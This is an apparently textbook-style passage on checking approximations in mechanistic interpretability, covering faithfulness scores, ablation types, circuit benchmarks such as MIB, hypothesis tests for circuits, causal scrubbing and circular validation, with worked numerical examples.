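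The graph had a larger advantage on two other image generators. Among images where the unmodified model got the colour wrong, the graph corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7% in SD3.5-medium, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-activation. A vision-language model was the only judge of these images. On FLUX.1[schnell], the same kind of automatic judge had also found fewer destroyed objects with the graph, but by a smaller margin than the human annotator had.

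## Testing an approximation before relying on it

An approximation can be wrong in several ways, and no single experiment detects them all. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because if the approximation fails one of them, the later tests are often unnecessary.

### Six tests and what each can refute

The first test is to run the frozen map or local replacement model on the recorded prompt, with nothing changed. It should reproduce the original output up to rounding error. If it doesn't, the code has a bug, which is all this test can detect.

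Then apply an intervention at increasing strength and compare each predicted change with an exact run. Take the attention head from the earlier examples, with scores 2 and 0 and values 1 and −1, and a patch that lowers the first score to 0:

| Share of the patch applied | Exact change | First-order gradient | Frozen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.045 | −0.042 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.299 | −0.210 | 0 |
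| 1 | −0.762 | −0.420 | 0 |

The gradient misses 7% of the change at a tenth of the patch's full strength and 45% at full strength. The frozen pattern misses all of it at every strength, because the score affects the output only through the pattern. Shrinking the intervention therefore helps diagnose an error. If the relative error goes to zero, the cause is curvature, and the approximation works within some range. If it levels off above zero, the approximation leaves out a pathway and will give wrong answers even for tiny interventions.

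The third test repeats the intervention but lets the frozen parts recompute, as in the comparison of frozen and exact attention. It can show that those parts matter, but only for the interventions tried.

The fourth test compares the result with a random control of the same size. If a circuit of 500 connections keeps 80% of the model's performance, we need to know how much 500 random connections keep. If suppressing a feature changes the answer, we need to know what a random direction of the same length does. If the control does equally well, the chosen components matter no more than random ones.

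The fifth test is to try the approximation on new prompts. Researchers choose thresholds, layers and steering strengths using a particular set of prompts, so good results on that set may only reflect how those settings were chosen. Changing only the names in a template is a weaker test than changing the wording.

Finally, compare the sign, size and ranking of the effects separately. Here are two invented sets of estimates for four components:

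| Component | Exact effect | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Approximations A and B both rank the components correctly by absolute effect. A has every sign right but halves every effect. B has the wrong sign for the third component, though its estimates for three others are close. The correlations with the exact effects are 1.00 for A and 0.91 for B, and neither correlation shows A's error in size or B's error in sign.

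### Faithfulness scores

To claim that a circuit explains a behaviour is to claim that the rest of the model hardly matters for it. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. If $m$ is a metric such as a logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated, the *normalised faithfulness* is

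$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model on this metric. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 for the circuit. Then $F = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80$. Under another kind of ablation, the fully ablated model might give −1.0 and the circuit 1.5, so $F = 2.5 / 5.0 = 0.50$. The model and the circuit are the same in both cases, so we can't judge the circuit from the score alone.

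The baseline also has to match the way the researcher runs the circuit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates only the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards that are outside its circuit, leaving all attention heads and earlier neurons intact, but its baseline ablates every head and every neuron. An empty circuit, with no late neurons, can therefore score well above zero. If the metric is 1.0 for the full model, 0.2 with everything ablated and 0.6 with only the late neurons ablated, the empty circuit scores 0.50. Running the empty circuit through the same procedure would show how much of the score comes from the parts left intact.

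Faithfulness tests only whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is also necessary, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates the circuit itself and computes a *completeness* score, which should be near 0. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls its version *kill* and scales it so that 1 means removing the circuit has as much effect as patching every candidate component.

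### What replaces an ablated component

The score depends on the ablation because each kind removes different information:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Everything, including output that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The average over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across those prompts |
| Resample | The value on another prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts |
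| Optimal | A constant chosen to minimise the model's loss | Whatever varies, with as little damage as a constant allows |

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024. It replaces a component's output with an optimised constant instead of an arbitrary zero. Finding the constant takes extra optimisation, and its value depends on the prompts used to choose it.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. They studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built to compute the proportion of "x" characters so far. One connection carries the position of each token to an attention head. Resampling leaves this information intact, because positions are the same on every prompt, so the circuit doesn't need to include the connection. It does under zero ablation, which destroys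 the information. Three automated methods that used or approximated resampling had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but only because that circuit had been determined by zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues had them score connections and compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires.

The choice of ablation therefore partly determines what the circuit must compute. With zero ablation, a circuit for the "Mary" prompts must work out that a name should come next, as well as pick the right one. Mean ablation over similar prompts supplies the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name.

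### Components, connections and averages

*Node ablation* replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it, while *edge ablation* replaces it for only one of them. If a circuit is defined as a set of connections but tested by keeping whole components, the test also keeps those components' connections that the circuit leaves out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared node and edge ablation on the same circuits. They found that keeping every outgoing connection raised accuracy by as much as 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can make a circuit that barely works on its own look nearly perfect.

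Wang and colleagues described their circuit for the "Mary" prompts as a set of connections, but tested it by ablating nodes, using averages at specific token positions. The circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Ablating edges (the connections between nodes) at the same positions best represents the original hypothesis, but it gave a median well over 100%. Replacing averages with resampled values lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position, and some combinations of settings gave scores below 0%. No two of the seven earlier studies they surveyed used the same settings.

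The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. The first method hides the two errors because they cancel, and the second gives very large weight to any prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero. On the "Mary" prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases as well as the average, because a circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many prompts.

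### Why a score above 1 is not a success

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The guitarist knew the song was too long", for example, "the song" first looks like the object of "knew" but is the subject of "was". They searched Pythia-70M for the sparse autoencoder features that determine whether the model continues a sentence according to the first reading or the second.

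Their circuit for this kind of sentence had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20, so it recovered a fifth of the model's preference. Another circuit, with 65 features, covered sentences that begin like "After the politician signed the bill" and continue with "was". Its faithfulness was 3.48, so its preference between the continuations was more than three times as strong as the full model's. A circuit with no preference would have been closer to the model's behaviour.

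Hanna and Mueller conclude that the second circuit probably lacks many of the features that work against its preferred continuation. In a hypothetical example, some features add 7 to a logit difference and others subtract 5, giving a total of 2. A circuit with all of the first group and none of the second scores 7 / 2 = 3.5. A circuit can also score exactly 1 while missing much of the mechanism. If it omits 3 units from each group, its total is 4 − 2 = 2, which matches the model. Hanna and Mueller also average the ratios of individual sentences, so a few sentences on which the model had almost no preference may have inflated the 3.48.

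As the researchers lowered the threshold for including features, the score approached 1 slowly and unevenly. It came close only with many hundreds of features, too many for them to interpret by hand.

The features they found still affect the model as expected. They discovered each circuit on only 24 sentences and held none back to test the score. But raising and suppressing selected features on almost 8,000 further sentences of each type reversed the model's preferences, while doing the same to random features had little effect. A circuit can therefore contain real causes of a behaviour without fully explaining it.

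### Scoring circuits of many sizes

A researcher can usually raise faithfulness by adding components, so a score means little without the circuit's size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, address this by testing each discovery method at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. They summarise the results in two ways. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, then

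$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk$$

The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help the model give the right answer, so higher is better, even above 1. The *circuit–model distance* (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so 0 is best and a score like 3.48 is poor. Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalises methods for finding components that work against the right answer, because including these in a small circuit lowers its faithfulness. This is a problem if the goal is to find important components, but a small circuit with the wrong balance of helpful and opposing components still doesn't behave like the model.

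Both integrals depend mostly on large circuits, because circuits with more than 20% of the connections cover 80% of the range. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore gives small circuits more weight. As a control, Mueller and colleagues scored random circuits, which had a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, roughly what the formula gives if a circuit recovers nothing until it contains half of the model's connections.

Exact patching doesn't always find the best circuit. On the "Mary" prompts, ranking connections by their exact individual effects gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gave 0.49, while the two versions of EAP-IG gave 0.02 and 0.01. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow. They also note that the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

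The benchmark also keeps a private test set. For the "Mary" prompts, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit can't succeed by fitting particular names.

### Is the circuit better than chance?

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests. *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. *Independence* requires the model's performance without the circuit to be unrelated to the full model's performance. *Minimality* requires each connection in the circuit to matter more than connections from random paths added for comparison.

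Two circuits compiled into toy models passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the one for induction passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for the "Mary" prompts and for completing a range of years passed none. About 20% of the connections in the "Mary" circuit and half of those in the years circuit could be removed without changing faithfulness much.

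Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the data don't reveal a difference, and a small dataset may not reveal one that exists. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also ran easier tests against random circuits made of complete paths from input to output. The "Mary" and years circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. This shows that the circuits aren't random, but not that they are nearly complete, because a random circuit of that size will often lack something essential. If a task needs 50 particular connections and each has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit will contain all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

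Removing a discovered circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. But removing the "Mary" or years circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model when activations were resampled, though not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Repeating the search and changing the prompts

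A further test is to repeat the circuit search and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues used the ACDC algorithm to find circuits for copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. They ran it three times on each combination of five Pythia models and five datasets (four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control set), producing 75 circuits. In the smallest model, 68–73% of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same frequency range, compared with 21–27% in Pythia-1.4B. Yet when each circuit was tested on the data from the other runs, its accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original level.

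Circuits for rare and common words also differed, but the differences had little to do with word frequency. To test whether the model copies these words by different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found for only one frequency range and added them to the core that all ranges shared. On average, the added connections improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on their own, and the small remaining advantage disappeared under zero ablation. The researchers call this pattern *phantom specialization* because the circuits only look specialised by frequency.

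The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits for common words reached 71.7% on rare words. The circuits for rare words were also larger, which may explain the gap. All 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but this control is easy to beat. The random connections didn't have to form paths, and in Pythia-1.4B each set contained only about 3% of the model's connections, so few of the sets would have linked the input to the output. The random paths used by Shi and colleagues are a harder control.

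*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term *strong circuit non-uniqueness* for cases in which two circuits with little overlap are both faithful. Some searches are more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three random seeds and different subsets of prompts, and the average overlap between circuits was between 0.86 and 1.0. Only repeating the search can show which case applies. If the circuits differ, finding a connection in one of them is not enough to support a claim about that connection.

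A circuit's score on new prompts is hard to interpret without its score on the original prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits for variants of the "Mary" prompts in GPT-2. A circuit found on prompts with three people scored −0.85 on those prompts and −0.03 on ordinary prompts with two. Because the circuit didn't work even on its original prompts, its low score on the ordinary ones doesn't show a failure to transfer.

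### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness scores test whether a circuit contains the right parts, but not whether the researcher has correctly described what those parts do. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tests the description. The researcher states a hypothesis as a claim about which activations can be swapped between inputs without affecting the behaviour, then makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the behaviour persists.

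A researcher can test the decision to freeze an attention pattern by swapping in a pattern from another sentence. Suppose the hypothesis is that a head's pattern depends on where the names are in a sentence, but not on which names they are. The head should then work equally well with a pattern from a sentence that has different names in the same places. If the logit difference falls, the original pattern contained information that the hypothesis left out.

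Redwood Research applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The test is hard to scale because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Passing the test also doesn't show that a hypothesis is the only explanation, since hypotheses that allow the same swaps get the same result.

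### Circular validation

A test is circular when it relies on the assumption it is supposed to check. Suppose removing a feature lowers a logit by 4, with 1 coming through the values that attention heads copy and 3 through changes in where the heads attend. A graph with frozen attention predicts a drop of 1. If the researcher tests this prediction on the original model with attention frozen there too, the measured drop is also 1, and the graph appears accurate. If attention is free to change during the test, the measured drop is 4.

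Such a test can still reveal other errors. The perturbation tests of local replacement models, for example, revealed errors in the transcoders. But passing such a test is no evidence that freezing attention was harmless, no matter how many prompts the researchers use.

Ablations can create the same problem. Mueller and colleagues found circuits by edge attribution patching with three kinds of ablation, then scored every circuit using ablation with activations from a paired prompt. In GPT-2 small, circuits found with that same ablation had a CMD of 0.03 on the "Mary" prompts, compared with 0.29 for circuits found with mean ablation and 0.30 for those found with optimal ablation. They expected this advantage because the search and the scoring used the same ablation.

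A second test used a model trained to contain a known circuit, so the rankings could be checked without ablating anything. The chance that a connection in the true circuit ranked above one outside it was 0.73 for paired prompts, 0.78 for mean ablation and 0.77 for optimal ablation, reversing the order from the first test. These differences are small and come from one artificial model. Still, the large advantage on the first test appears to come more from the match between search and scoring than from a better search.

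Researchers can avoid circularity by unfreezing the frozen components or by scoring the circuit with a different ablation. For instance, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured necessity and specificity with zero ablation, then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation. Changing the prompt text is even better when possible, because the model then computes every activation itself.

### What to report

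A reader needs the following information to judge a result that depends on an approximation:

- which quantities are frozen, linearised or replaced, and on which prompt or dataset;
- the intervention, its strength, and where the predictions begin to fail as the strength grows;
- the result of the same intervention with the frozen parts released;
- the ablation value and the prompts behind it, the token positions, and whether the test ablates components or connections;
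- the metric for the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, along with any parts left intact and the order of averaging;
- the circuit's size, and the score of an empty circuit and of random circuits that connect input to output;
- results on prompts that played no part in the search, next to the results on the original prompts;
- errors in sign, size and ranking, with the spread across prompts;
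- how much the circuit changes when the search is repeated;
- every assumption that the approximation and its test have in common.
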